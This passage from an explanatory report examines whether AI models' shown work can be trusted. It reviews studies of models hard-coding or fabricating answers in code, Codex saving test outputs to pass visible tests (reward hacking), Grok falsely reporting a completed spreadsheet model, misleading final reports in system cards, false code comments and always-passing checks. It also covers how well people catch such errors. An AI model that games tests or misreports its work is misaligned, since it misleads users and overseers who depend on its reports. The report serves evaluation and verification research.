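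A second example involves code that certainly ran. The problem asks for the typical speed of rising air currents, which a standard formula calculates from the flow of heat at the ground:

speed = (g / T × F × z)^(1/3)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the air temperature, z is the depth of the layer of air and F is the heat flow at the ground. The problem gives the average heat flow through the layer instead of F. Since the flow decreases steadily from the ground to zero at the top, the average is half of F, and the model has to double it before using the formula.

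In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote a code comment that correctly described the given value, 0.67, as a layer average, but put 0.67 straight into a formula that needed twice that value. The program returned 2.80 meters per second instead of 3.53, and running it again would give the same result. Because the comment is true and the formula is standard, a reader would have to know which heat flow the formula needs to notice the mistake. This looks like an honest error, and the comment helps an expert find it.

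### Real runs in place of an argument

A code run can also be real and accurately described but still fail to establish the answer. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (*From Proof to Program*, 2025) call one version of this "tool-induced myopia". It happens when a model that can run code narrows its reasoning to what the code can compute, for example by testing many cases when the problem calls for a proof.

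They used GPT-5 to select 1,679 competition mathematics problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. They then tested seven models on 1,000 of these problems, with and without a code tool. The last three rows of the table cover only solutions that reached the right answer.

| Average over seven models | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Steps of the reference solution that were missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
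| Solution preferred in a side-by-side comparison | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Score from a model trained to check steps | 76.7% | 71.1% |

Access to code increased accuracy by as much as 19.3 percentage points, for OpenAI's o4-mini, but the written solutions became somewhat worse on average. The more tool calls a solution used, the worse it generally compared with the same model's solutions without code. With code, the models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions.

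The average differences are modest, and not every model fits the pattern. Claude Opus 4's solutions with code won 58.6% of the comparisons against its solutions without code. GPT-5 judged the comparisons and was also one of the models tested. Counting missing steps can also penalize a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference.

The researchers also read some solutions themselves. For each model, they considered solutions that had the right answer but scored poorly on the automatic measures, and took the ten with the most missing steps. They found tool-induced myopia in 38 of these 70 solutions (54.3%). Because they picked suspicious solutions, the rate among all solutions is probably lower.

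One of their examples is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash started with algebra and found the set from 6 to 11, since 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then switched to a Python script that tried starting numbers in order up to some limit. The script found two more sets, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7, and the model wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

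The answer is right, and the script is good evidence for the three sets it found, but it does not prove that no set exists beyond the search limit. A short argument can rule those out. If the set starts at n, the smallest possible sum of two products is n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2), and the largest single product is (n+4)(n+5). The sum is larger than the product for every n above 6, so no set can start above 6. Checking the first six starting numbers would then finish the proof.

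Readers can at least see from Gemini's wording that the conclusion rests on a search. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that less capable models often left cues like "one numerically finds", while stronger models like GPT-5 substituted code output for a derivation without any such cue. Omitting the cue is worse for honesty, because a reader who sees a confident solution may assume that the model has an argument for it.

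This problem arises when an answer contains words like "always", "never" or "the best". Suppose a model tries 500 combinations of interest rates and loan lengths, and refinancing saves money in all of them. If it reports that refinancing always saves money, the real output supports that claim only for those 500 combinations. The problem doesn't arise when someone wants a single loan balance, because the run is then the whole calculation, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues do not count that kind of computation as a fault.

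The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. First, they added a sentence to each problem telling the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the resulting solutions to the model's usual ones 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Second, they trained the model on pairs of solutions with the same results, teaching it to favor the one that reasoned through the problem over the one that relied on code. The judge preferred the retrained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%, but the solutions' score from the step-checking model fell from 85.9% to 83.3%.

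## Code that runs but does not compute the answer

A program can run and return a number without calculating anything. This one gives the wrong balance from the compound-interest example every time:

`def balance(deposit, rate, years): return 14701`

The function has a sensible name and takes the right inputs, but it ignores them. The 14701 is a hard-coded value, a number typed in where a computation should be. The code really runs, unlike in fabricated execution, so a log would be genuine. Re-execution, which means running the code again and comparing the results, would only produce the same number.

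Adikari and Herath (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, measured how often inexpensive models write code that runs but does not compute the answer. They used Project Euler, a public collection of mathematical programming puzzles that each have a single numerical answer. They asked Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to solve 992 of the first 1,000 puzzles, each with a Java method (a self-contained piece of a program).

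Haiku worked in two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and the other two models worked only in Cursor, which made four combinations of model and tool. Each combination received two prompts, one asking for a hundred methods per file and the other for a separate file per puzzle, so there were eight configurations. Both prompts told the model not to insert known answers and to keep its first attempt without checking it.

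The models wrote 7,593 methods, all with the required name and format, but 2,913 of them (38.4%) did not compute the value they returned. The share ranged from 4.7% for Haiku in Cursor with separate files to 87.0% for GPT-5.4 mini with shared files. These figures exclude 246 methods that did a real calculation and then replaced its result with a typed-in number. Including them raises the overall share to 41.6%.

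Of the 1,843 methods that returned a typed-in number, only 92 returned the published answer. The match rate was 44.3% for the first 100 puzzles, which people have discussed widely online, and 0.1% from puzzle 401 onward. The models had probably memorized some of the early answers and invented the later ones. The ban on known answers, read literally, covered only the 92 correct numbers, but the other 1,751 also went against the purpose of the request, because the prompt asked for logic that solves the problem.

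Adikari and Herath then ran the code with a one-minute limit for each puzzle. It returned 6,981 answers, of which 900 (12.9%) were correct. Methods that were real attempts at a solution did better, but only 19.3% of their answers were correct. Only these methods ran out of time, while the invented placeholders returned an answer for every request, so a developer who judged the code by how smoothly it ran would have preferred the placeholders.

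### How easily each evasion is seen

The methods avoided the calculation in several ways, listed here from the easiest to notice to the hardest:

| What the method returned | Methods | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in place of a number | 100 | The output itself |
| An invented number, with a comment admitting it is a placeholder | 317 | The comment |
| A typed-in number with no calculation | 1,280 | A search for constants |
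| A number manufactured from the puzzle's position in the list | 792 | Reading the routine or timing it |

Adikari and Herath put the remaining 424 methods in a class for code that never sets an answer.

One of the sentences, "Logic to compute S(10^12)", is clearly a placeholder. That is fairly honest if someone reads the code, but the comment doesn't appear beside the number when the program runs. A bare constant has no such warning, but software can detect it. The researchers' software traced the value each method returned back through any variables, so it would have caught 14701 even if the code had first stored it as `result`.

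### A routine that manufactures answers

The last form came from GPT-5.4 mini in the configuration with shared files. It wrote a routine called `generatedAnswer`, whose only input is the puzzle's number in the list. The routine starts with this line:

`long value = questionNumber * 97L + 13L;`

For puzzle 700, that gives 67,913. The next line sets how many times the routine will scramble this value:

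`int iterations = 5 + (questionNumber % 7);`

The percent sign gives the remainder after a division. Since 700 divides evenly by 7, there are five rounds. Each round begins by multiplying the value by 31 and adding a small remainder, where `i` counts the rounds from zero:

`value = value * 31L + (questionNumber % (i + 3));`

Two more lines scramble the binary digits. The first is:

`value ^= (value << 7);`

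This shifts a copy of the value seven binary places to the left and combines it with the original, putting a 1 wherever the two differ. The second does the same with a copy shifted nine places to the right:

`value ^= (value >>> 9);`

Simple random-number generators use steps like these. After one round, 67,913 has become 271,049,761. By the fourth, the value no longer fits in the 64 binary digits that Java allows, so Java drops the excess. This can make the number negative, and the final line removes any minus sign:

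`return Math.abs(value);`

For puzzle 700, the routine returns 4,236,043,119,289,803,748. It would return the same number if someone completely rewrote the puzzle, because nothing in the routine depends on what the puzzle asks.

A search for constants doesn't catch this, because the code calculates the value it returns. The code contains constants, such as 97 and 31, but so do most legitimate programs, and none of them is the answer. A search for duplicates doesn't catch it either, because each hard puzzle gets its own number instead of all of them getting 42.

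The routine supplied the answers for 792 methods, and none of the answers was correct. Exactly 792 of the supplied puzzles were numbered above 200, and all of the model's real attempts in this configuration were on puzzles numbered 200 or below. The model seems to have handled the first 200 puzzles individually and then used the routine for the rest.

Adikari and Herath mention two signs that expose it: a running time about a thousand times shorter than any real attempt, and a score of exactly zero. Only someone who has the answers can check the score. The size of the numbers is another clue, because the scrambling spreads them across the whole 64-bit range. About nine in ten have 19 digits, which would look odd for a puzzle that asks for a small count. Anyone who opened the routine could also see that it never uses the puzzle, so a programmer who reads it is much more likely to catch it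 than these automatic searches are.

The exact percentages call for some caution because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the overall share as 38.4% in one place and 37.8% in another, and the number of classes in its classification as both six and eight. It says admitted placeholders make up 16.1% of the methods that computed nothing, but 317 out of 2,913 is 10.9%. It also classifies the 792 manufactured answers as code that never sets an answer, although all of those methods returned a number. In GPT-5.4 mini's other configuration, the totals imply that 36 correct answers came from methods in that class. Some of those methods may have called code elsewhere that did the calculation, which the classification missed.

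Adikari and Herath ran each configuration only once, so they can't tell whether differences between configurations are due to chance. With shared files, Haiku skipped the calculation more often in Cursor (28.6%) than in Claude Code (17.9%) on the same puzzles. With separate files, it skipped the calculation less often in Cursor (4.8%) than in Claude Code (18.3%).

The conditions also encouraged the models to make things up. The models were small, many puzzles were hard, and the prompts ruled out testing and revision and didn't invite the model to say when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The results show that a model can write code when asked without doing the calculation, but they don't show how often frontier models do this.

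### Evidence from stronger models

Stronger coding agents sometimes hard-code results too. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on building 30 large programs. The agents could run one set of tests as they worked, and a second, hidden set checked whether the same features worked in combination.

One task was to build a compiler, which translates a program's source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognized each test program and produced the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The saved outputs were correct, unlike most of the typed-in Project Euler answers, so the visible tests could not reveal the shortcut.

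Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software choosing among Codex's attempts kept the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. A check of outputs alone can therefore favor hard-coded results over a real but imperfect program.

Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The benchmark counts any gap between visible and hidden test scores as "reward hacking", but an unfinished program isn't necessarily a falsification. The gaps were smaller for stronger models but did not disappear.

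The companies' own reports cover newer models but measure slightly different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives the share of training episodes in which a model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. On a common set of tasks, this was 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6. The automatic screen flagged only clear-cut cases, so it probably missed others, and training tasks are not a sample of user requests.

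Anthropic also looked for attempts to cheat by finding answers, existing solutions or hidden tests that the task had not provided. On another set of shared tasks, it flagged such attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Cheating that earned a reward was much rarer, at about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1 on a large group of coding tasks. Whether an attempt was improper often depended on the context, so the 20% to 28% figures don't measure how often the models were dishonest.

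OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading final reports, such as false claims to have completed or verified something. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as the newer Astra. That is evidence of improvement, but we can learn little from it about how often either model misleads people in ordinary use.

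A test closer to hard-coding uses programming problems that have no legitimate solution. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, used a hack on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. These rates would overstate the risk for a loan balance, which a frontier model can easily calculate without a hack. None of these sources measures how often frontier models hard-code results in everyday calculations.

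### Working code with a false description

Comments and function names are also part of the shown work, but their meaning has no effect on what the code does. Adikari and Herath found that, of the 2,913 methods that did not compute their answers, 2,549 had no comment about it and 18 had a comment claiming that the value had been computed. They argue that these 18 matter more than their number suggests, because a constant with a false comment is more likely to pass code review than one with no comment. A reviewer might be suspicious of `return 14701`, but less so if the comment beside it reads "deposit compounded annually for 7 years".

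False descriptions were much more common when Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked for programs that cannot exist. They gave 270 such requests to 17 models with downloadable weights and between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters. Some requests were for tasks that contradict a mathematical result, and others were for software packages that nobody has published. The models produced code with no real basis 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. Most of the other responses offered legitimate help, such as correcting a misspelled package name.

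One request was for a program that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. That is impossible, because the program has to remember which items it has already seen. A model could nevertheless answer with something like this:

`def count_in_fixed_memory(stream): return len(set(stream))`

The function returns the right count and would pass tests on short lists. But `set` stores every distinct item, so memory use grows with the stream, which makes the function's name inaccurate.

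Dasu and colleagues judged that 43% of the baseless responses contained code that could run but had a comment, name or explanation that made a false claim. The share was 80% for requests that contradicted a mathematical result. Some of these responses included a caveat. Responses with code that could run and no caveat made up 21% of all the baseless responses.

The false explanations could be elaborate. One request relied on an invented guarantee about how Intel processors write to memory. The open model gpt-oss-120b made up a quotation from Intel's manual to support the guarantee, then wrote a program that depended on it.

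An AI judge sorted the responses by reading them, without running the code. Its labels matched a researcher's on 29 of the 30 responses checked. The researchers asked for programs rather than numbers and made the requests impossible on purpose, so the rates don't apply to ordinary calculations. Larger models wrote baseless code for 32% of the mathematically impossible requests, compared with 84% for the smallest models.

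Wording also affected the results. Requests presented as examples for internal documentation led to baseless code 64% of the time, compared with 44% for requests that began as a quick question. Each request appeared with only one wording, so some of that difference may come from the tasks themselves.

In another 47% of the baseless responses, the code installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist, so it would fail before it ran. Checking package names against a public registry would catch many of these, but not the false descriptions attached to working code, which uses only real packages.

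## Formulas in spreadsheets

A spreadsheet formula avoids some of the problems with displayed code. The spreadsheet runs the formula and puts the result in the same cell, so the model has no separate output to invent or miscopy. Excel can draw arrows between a formula and the cells it uses, so a reader can trace a balance back to the deposit and the interest rate. The result updates when an input changes, but it may be out of date if someone has switched the workbook to manual calculation.

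Changing the rate to 6%, as in the earlier test, therefore exposes a typed-in balance, even a correct one. But a reader who only checks whether the result changes can miss a number typed in partway through the calculation. The table shows what three versions of the compound-interest sheet display at different rates. In the third version, each year's row adds interest to the balance above it, except in year 3, where the model typed in the balance.

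| Version of the sheet | At 5% | At 6% | At 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live formula | 14,071.00 | 15,036.30 | 10,000.00 |
| Typed-in balance | 14,071.00 | 14,071.00 | 14,071.00 |
| Yearly rows, with year 3 typed in | 14,071.00 | 14,614.75 | 11,576.25 |

All three versions look right at a rate of 5%. At 6%, the result in the version with yearly rows changes, but it is $421.55 too low. A rate of 0% is a better test, because the balance should then equal the deposit, which the reader can check without a calculator.

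The reader has to test each input separately. The formula `=B1*(1+0.05)^B3` uses the deposit and the number of years but not the cell that contains the rate. The 0% test also doesn't reveal every mistake. The simple-interest formula gives $10,000 at 0% too, so the reader has to look at the formula to find that error.

### Typed numbers in models' workbooks

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl et al., 2026) tested AI agents on building complete financial workbooks, using tasks from modeling competitions and a professional training course. Several products, including ChatGPT Pro and the Excel add-ins from OpenAI and Anthropic, tended to type in values instead of writing formulas. The values were usually correct, which suggests the agents had calculated them somewhere else. In a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, the web version of Claude filled the output columns with correct numbers and no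 formulas. In another task, Claude for Excel entered an entire model as typed values, including revenue that it should have calculated from the number of orders and the price.

GPT-5.4, running in the researchers' own agent software, typed plain numbers into 24.7% of the cells on its answer sheets. Agents also typed numbers inside formulas. For example, Claude for Excel wrote the ratio of overhead costs to revenue as 0.26 in a formula instead of referring to the cell that contained the ratio.

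An agent that pastes numbers into a spreadsheet instead of writing formulas is usually guilty of poor craft rather than falsification. If it calculated a number correctly in Python, the number in the cell is correct, but the reader cannot trace or test it. The agent falsifies its work if it tells the user that the workbook calculates the number.

The clearest falsification in the study came from Grok 4.20, a model from xAI. The task was to work out how cash flows from a project to its lenders and investors, and the reference solution contains 20,925 formulas. Grok used its tools eight times, wrote no new formulas and reported a "complete dynamic 30-year integrated model" with made-up answers. Anyone who looked for formulas in the workbook could have discovered this quickly, but Grok's message alone gave no warning. Other models also left tasks unfinished, but Yen and colleagues saw this pattern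 of giving up and then reporting success only in Grok.

A live formula can also be wrong while its current result is right. In one workbook, Claude had to add up four quarters of earnings but used a range that was off by one quarter. The quarterly figures were so close together that the final answers still came out as expected. Checking those answers against the answer key would have missed the mistake, but reading the range reveals it, and a large change to one quarter's earnings would too.

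### Correct, live and still failing

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard with a second benchmark, MBABench-2.0, described in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. They wrote 101 new construction tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced modeler an estimated 33 hours. They tested more than 20 agents, which combined eight models with different products and tools, and graded each workbook on up to 126 of 129 criteria, most of which concern layout, documentation and formulas.

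To pass a task, an agent had to answer every question correctly and break no more than a few of the other criteria. Poeltl and colleagues rejected a typed-in numerical answer even if it was correct, because a reviewer can't tell whether the workbook calculated it or the agent copied it from another program. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. An AI judge graded most of the criteria and missed about 11% of the violations that human experts found in a sample, so the true share of acceptable workbooks is probably lower.

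Many of the failures were unrelated to the accuracy of the numbers. One task asked for a daily financial model covering ten years, with 130 questions. Only Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's web-based agent, answered all 130 correctly. It still failed because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year period, and the financial model broke when key inputs changed substantially. A user would have had correct answers but couldn't have safely used the workbook to test what happens if the project starts a year later.

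Numerical accuracy was also limited. The best agent got every answer right 59% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty or harder, and 45% of the time on the hardest group. For agents built on Claude and GPT models, 85% of the workbooks with wrong answers went wrong because the agent misread the instructions or lacked professional judgment. One agent paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. In the ten-year task, seven agents reported the balance of an equity account, 933.6 million, instead of the requested cash-flow movement, 26.4 million.

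These look like honest errors, and live formulas help only some readers find them. Readers who know the instructions can see from the formula that the agent calculated the wrong quantity, but those who only test whether the formula responds to its inputs will find nothing wrong.

Poeltl and colleagues report that agents generally delivered live formulas driven by a central set of assumptions, and that hidden sheets, hidden rows and white text on a white background were rare. They don't report how often agents typed in numbers where formulas belonged, but typed numbers often turned up on summary pages. In one workbook by Gemini 3.8 Flash, the summary held 61 typed-in values and no formulas. Those values may all have been right when delivered, but they won't update if someone corrects an assumption, and a busy manager may read only the summary.

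### Formulas too long to follow

A formula can be live and fully visible but so long that a reviewer can't realistically check it. Yen and colleagues illustrate this with a company that has $10 million of debt, $2.2 million of annual earnings and $400,000 in cash. In a version adapted from theirs, the company pays 5% interest, plus 2 percentage points if its debt is more than four times its earnings, or 1 point if it is more than three times. It also pays a $50,000 penalty if its cash is below $500,000. With these inputs in cells B1 to B6, one formula gives the total cost:

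`=B1*(B4+IF(B1/B2>4,2%,IF(B1/B2>3,1%,0%)))+IF(B3<B5,B6,0)`

Debt is about 4.55 times earnings, so the company pays 7% interest, or $700,000, and the penalty brings the total to $750,000. If the model writes 5 where the formula should have 4, the extra interest drops to 1 percentage point and the cell shows $650,000, which looks just as plausible. If the sheet had separate rows for the debt ratio, the extra interest and the penalty, anyone who knew the loan terms could see that 1% is wrong for a ratio of 4.55.

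This formula is short compared with some that agents wrote. Poeltl and colleagues recommend splitting any formula that nests more than about three functions. They describe a workbook in which Fable 5.1 answered a hard task correctly, but with nested formulas across roughly 150,000 cells. The reviewer may not need to read all of them, since a formula copied consistently along a row needs to be read only once. But on harder tasks the agents also wrote fewer notes explaining their formulas, so the reviewer must work out the logic alone.

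Long formulas are bad practice even when they are correct, and they can hide errors from the agent itself. Yen and colleagues found that some of the very long formulas written by Claude's web version returned nonsensical values. Splitting the calculation into steps would have made the faulty part easier to find.

### Checks that always pass

Financial workbooks usually include checks, which are formulas that test whether the other formulas make sense. Some checks pass even when those formulas are wrong, so a page of passing checks can be falsely reassuring.

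GPT-6 Astra produced one such check when it set each forecast to the average of the past five years:

minimum of past values ≤ forecast ≤ maximum of past values

An average always lies between the smallest and largest of its inputs, so this check will pass whatever the five values are. Suppose a company's costs over five years were 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140. The forecast is 120, and the check passes. If someone enters the last figure as 1,400 by mistake, the forecast rises to 372, but the maximum rises to 1,400, so the check still passes. It could catch a forecast that someone had overwritten with a number outside the range, but it doesn't test whether the forecast is reasonable.

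Most agents built checks that compare a workbook's results only with its own inputs. A useful sense check needs something from outside the calculation, such as typical costs for similar companies or a limit that the result can't exceed. In one task, an agent let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the estimated market about 50 times too large. Checking that the share stayed at or below 100% would have caught the error. Fable 5.1 often compared its results with outside ranges, but sometimes it derived the ranges from the workbook's own inputs.

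Even a good check is no help if the summary of the checks ignores it. Many workbooks have a master flag, a single cell that shows whether any check has failed. Grok 4.6 wrote this one:

`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")`

COUNTIF counts the cells in a range that match a given value, here the word "FAIL". Suppose 23 of the 24 checks in D7 to D30 show "PASS" and the other shows `#VALUE!`, the error Excel displays when a formula receives the wrong type of data. No cell contains "FAIL", so the count is zero and the flag shows "OK". One check has not run properly, and the reader can't tell whether it would have passed.

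Counting the passes instead fixes this:

`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"PASS")=24,"OK","FAIL")`

Now the count is 23, and the flag shows "FAIL". Poeltl and colleagues found flags that showed "OK" even though the underlying checks were broken in dozens of workbooks made by several agents. In a related case, a summary by Claude Opus 5 read "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt schedule contained `#NAME?` errors, which mean that Excel doesn't recognize something in a formula.

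A false "OK" misleads the reader, but there is no evidence that the agents meant it to. People could easily make the same mistake with COUNTIF. A reader can test a flag by breaking one of the checks, for instance by typing a word into a cell that should hold a number, and seeing whether the flag changes.

Some labels were false, although the consequences were small. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol all marked sheets as "rounded to $0.01" when the formulas kept full precision and rounded only the display. Two amounts of $1.004 would appear as $1.00 each, with a total of $2.01. A reader who trusted the label would think the addition was wrong.

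### Rows that are missing

All of these tests apply to what the model put in the workbook. They don't help when the problem is something it left out.

Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) studied this kind of failure, among others, in *GDP.xlsx*. Their benchmark contains 70 requests written by professionals in 13 fields, each about a complete workbook or data file. The agents had to answer in text, and the grading required a full list with nothing extra for more than half of the requests. The best of 20 model configurations, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion in 38.3% of its attempts, and the median was 19.3%. The professionals based the requests on work where AI models had already failed them, so these figures probably understate how often models answer ordinary spreadsheet questions correctly.

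One request asked for a table of the tenancies in a rent workbook that had a discount about to end or a still-usable break clause, which lets a tenant leave early. Nine tenancies qualified. The model Muse Spark 1.3 listed six, all correctly, but missed the three that qualified only because of a break clause. Those clauses were on a separate tab, and a filter hid one of the three.

Checking the six listed tenancies would confirm every one of them. Suppose the model had also put their rents in a spreadsheet and added them with `=SUM(C2:C7)`. Tracing the total's inputs would lead to six real rents, and changing any of them would change the total by the right amount. The three missing rents would not appear anywhere in the spreadsheet, so in the earlier formula for revealing a falsification, the chance that the shown work contains a trace is close to zero.

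The request named two conditions, and all six tenancies qualified under the first, so a careful reader might have asked why none qualified only through a break clause. Other omissions give the reader no such clue. When asked for the codes that a medical study used to record patients who had not left home for over four weeks, GPT-6 Astra gave three of the eight codes with the right values, and nothing in its list suggested that the other five were missing.

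To find an omission, the reader needs something to compare the answer with, such as the original file or an independent count. The reader can ask the model to list every tenancy, including those that don't qualify, with a reason for each decision, and then compare the number of rows with the number of tenancies in the workbook. The reader can also find a wrong exclusion by checking the reason given for it, such as "no break clause". Garre and colleagues point out that a few lines of Python can list every tab, comment, filter and embedded image in a workbook, so an agent can make a fairly thorough search before it answers.

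An incomplete list is usually an error rather than a falsification, unless the model claims to have searched everything. Garre and colleagues describe a case that is harder to classify. A user asked about products that needed certification, and GPT-6 Astra recommended two of them. It also stated that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification. Another tab did identify this, and it showed that only one of the two products was cleared.

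Astra may have opened that tab and misunderstood it, which would make its statement an honest error. Or it may never have opened the tab and presented a partial search as a complete one, much like the agents that Smyth and colleagues caught claiming to have reviewed files they had not opened. The answer reads the same in both cases, so only a record of which tabs Astra opened could show which happened.

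## Whether readers find the errors in shown work

A balance growing at 5% shouldn't jump from $13,400.96 to $14,701.00 in one year. Anyone who knows where to look can see this error, but a reader who has just received the list doesn't know where to look or whether it contains an error. In the earlier formula for revealing a falsification, d is the chance that a check finds the trace. Several research groups have measured something close to d by giving people shown work, some of it wrong, and asking them to judge the answer.

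The most useful measure is false acceptance, the share of wrong answers that readers judge to be correct. The share of right answers they accept also matters, because a reader who rejects every answer has zero false acceptance but gets no use from the model. Most of the errors in these experiments were ordinary model mistakes or errors planted by the researchers, not falsifications. But a reader who misses a planted wrong number would presumably also miss the same number if a model had made it up.

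### Planted errors in school mathematics

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 125 students at two US universities could find errors in solutions to word problems for schoolchildren. Each student checked ten solutions of four to seven steps, with no time limit, and had to identify the faulty step in any solution they judged wrong. One problem asks for the area of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The answer is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet. A faulty solution might multiply 60 by 120, the lengths in inches, and give the result as 7,200 square feet.

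Each student saw all ten solutions in the same format. One group read plain steps. The other three groups had interactive displays with color-coded quantities and a summary of the problem. One display showed the same reasoning in text that appeared one step at a time, another in lines resembling program code, and the third in a graph with arrows between the quantities.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
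|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like display | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The students' verdict scores are less impressive than they look, because nine of the ten solutions each student judged were wrong. Someone who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. Zhou and colleagues wanted each student to see all nine error types, and they argue that adding nine correct solutions would have tired the students. Locating the faulty step is a better measure, since a random guess among four to seven steps is right only 14% to 25% of the time.

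The share of correct verdicts does limit what the false acceptance rate could be. Students who read plain steps gave 73.5% correct verdicts. They must have rejected 70.6% of the wrong solutions if all of them recognized the one correct solution, and 81.7% if none did, so they accepted between 18% and 29% of the wrong solutions. The same calculation gives 5% to 16% for students with the graph, so they accepted fewer wrong solutions whichever assumption is right.

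The paper gives the same test statistic, 13.12, for the differences in verdicts, in locating the step and in time. Three different outcomes would almost never produce the same figure, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. Separate comparisons with plain steps favored each interactive format on verdicts and on locating the step, although only narrowly for the interactive text. None of the differences in time were statistically significant.

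The conditions also made errors unusually easy to find. University students were checking arithmetic meant for children, and after a few solutions they could have noticed that most were wrong. With plain steps, they still failed to find the faulty step about a third of the time. A user who asks for a loan balance normally expects the answer to be right and may look less carefully.

Zhou and colleagues had no group that saw only the answers. Their results show that some ways of displaying the work are better than others, but not whether plain steps are better than no steps. A university student can solve the bathroom problem from scratch, and might notice that 7,200 square feet is wrong just as easily without seeing any steps.

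### Judging answers with and without the work

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 university students to judge a model's answers to competition mathematics problems. The students had all passed a test of judging similar solutions. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with the model's full justification. They had no calculator or scratch paper and at most four minutes for each answer. Half of the 40 answers in the pool were right.

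The students' judgments were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the justification. With about 152 judgments in each condition, the difference is four judgments, so it isn't evidence that the work made the students less accurate. There is also no sign that the work helped, even though these students were capable of following it.

Shown work may add little for people who can solve the problem themselves. Zhu and colleagues also used three small AI models as raters and made them answer immediately, without working anything out. These raters judged 55.0% of the answers correctly without the justification and 84.8% with it. People who can't solve the problem themselves might also benefit.

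Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people in roughly that position. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment.

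There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answers, and another also saw the model's full reasoning trace. A third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what most commercial products show. The last two saw explanations written afterward by a different model, which gave one group arguments that the answer was right and the other group arguments for and against it.

Because half the answers were wrong, false acceptance follows from two of the published figures:

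false acceptance = 1 − (2 × correct verdicts − right answers accepted)

The share of correct verdicts is the average of two rates, the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. With the reasoning trace, people gave correct verdicts 60.4% of the time and accepted 76.0% of right answers, so they rejected 44.8% of wrong answers (2 × 60.4 − 76.0) and accepted the other 55.2%.

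| What people saw | Correct verdicts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55.2% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52.2% |
| Supporting explanation | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues also report false acceptance directly in another table, with slightly different results: 54.2% for the answer alone, 54.0% for the trace, 51.0% for the summary, 58.0% for the supporting explanation and 46.9% for arguments on both sides. By either set of figures, people accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw, roughly as many as if they had decided by tossing a coin.

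The reasoning trace made people about 15 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer and hardly changed how often they accepted a wrong one. It therefore helped them somewhat to tell the two apart, but someone who asks for the work in order to catch made-up numbers would have gained little from it.

Palod and colleagues read their results more harshly. They call reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative", and say these led people to accept answers whether or not they were right. That fits the figures for the supporting explanation, which raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, but not those for the trace. They also write that traces increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their table, false trust was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3%, and fell to 41.9% with the trace.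 They attribute the high baseline to the participants' limited knowledge.

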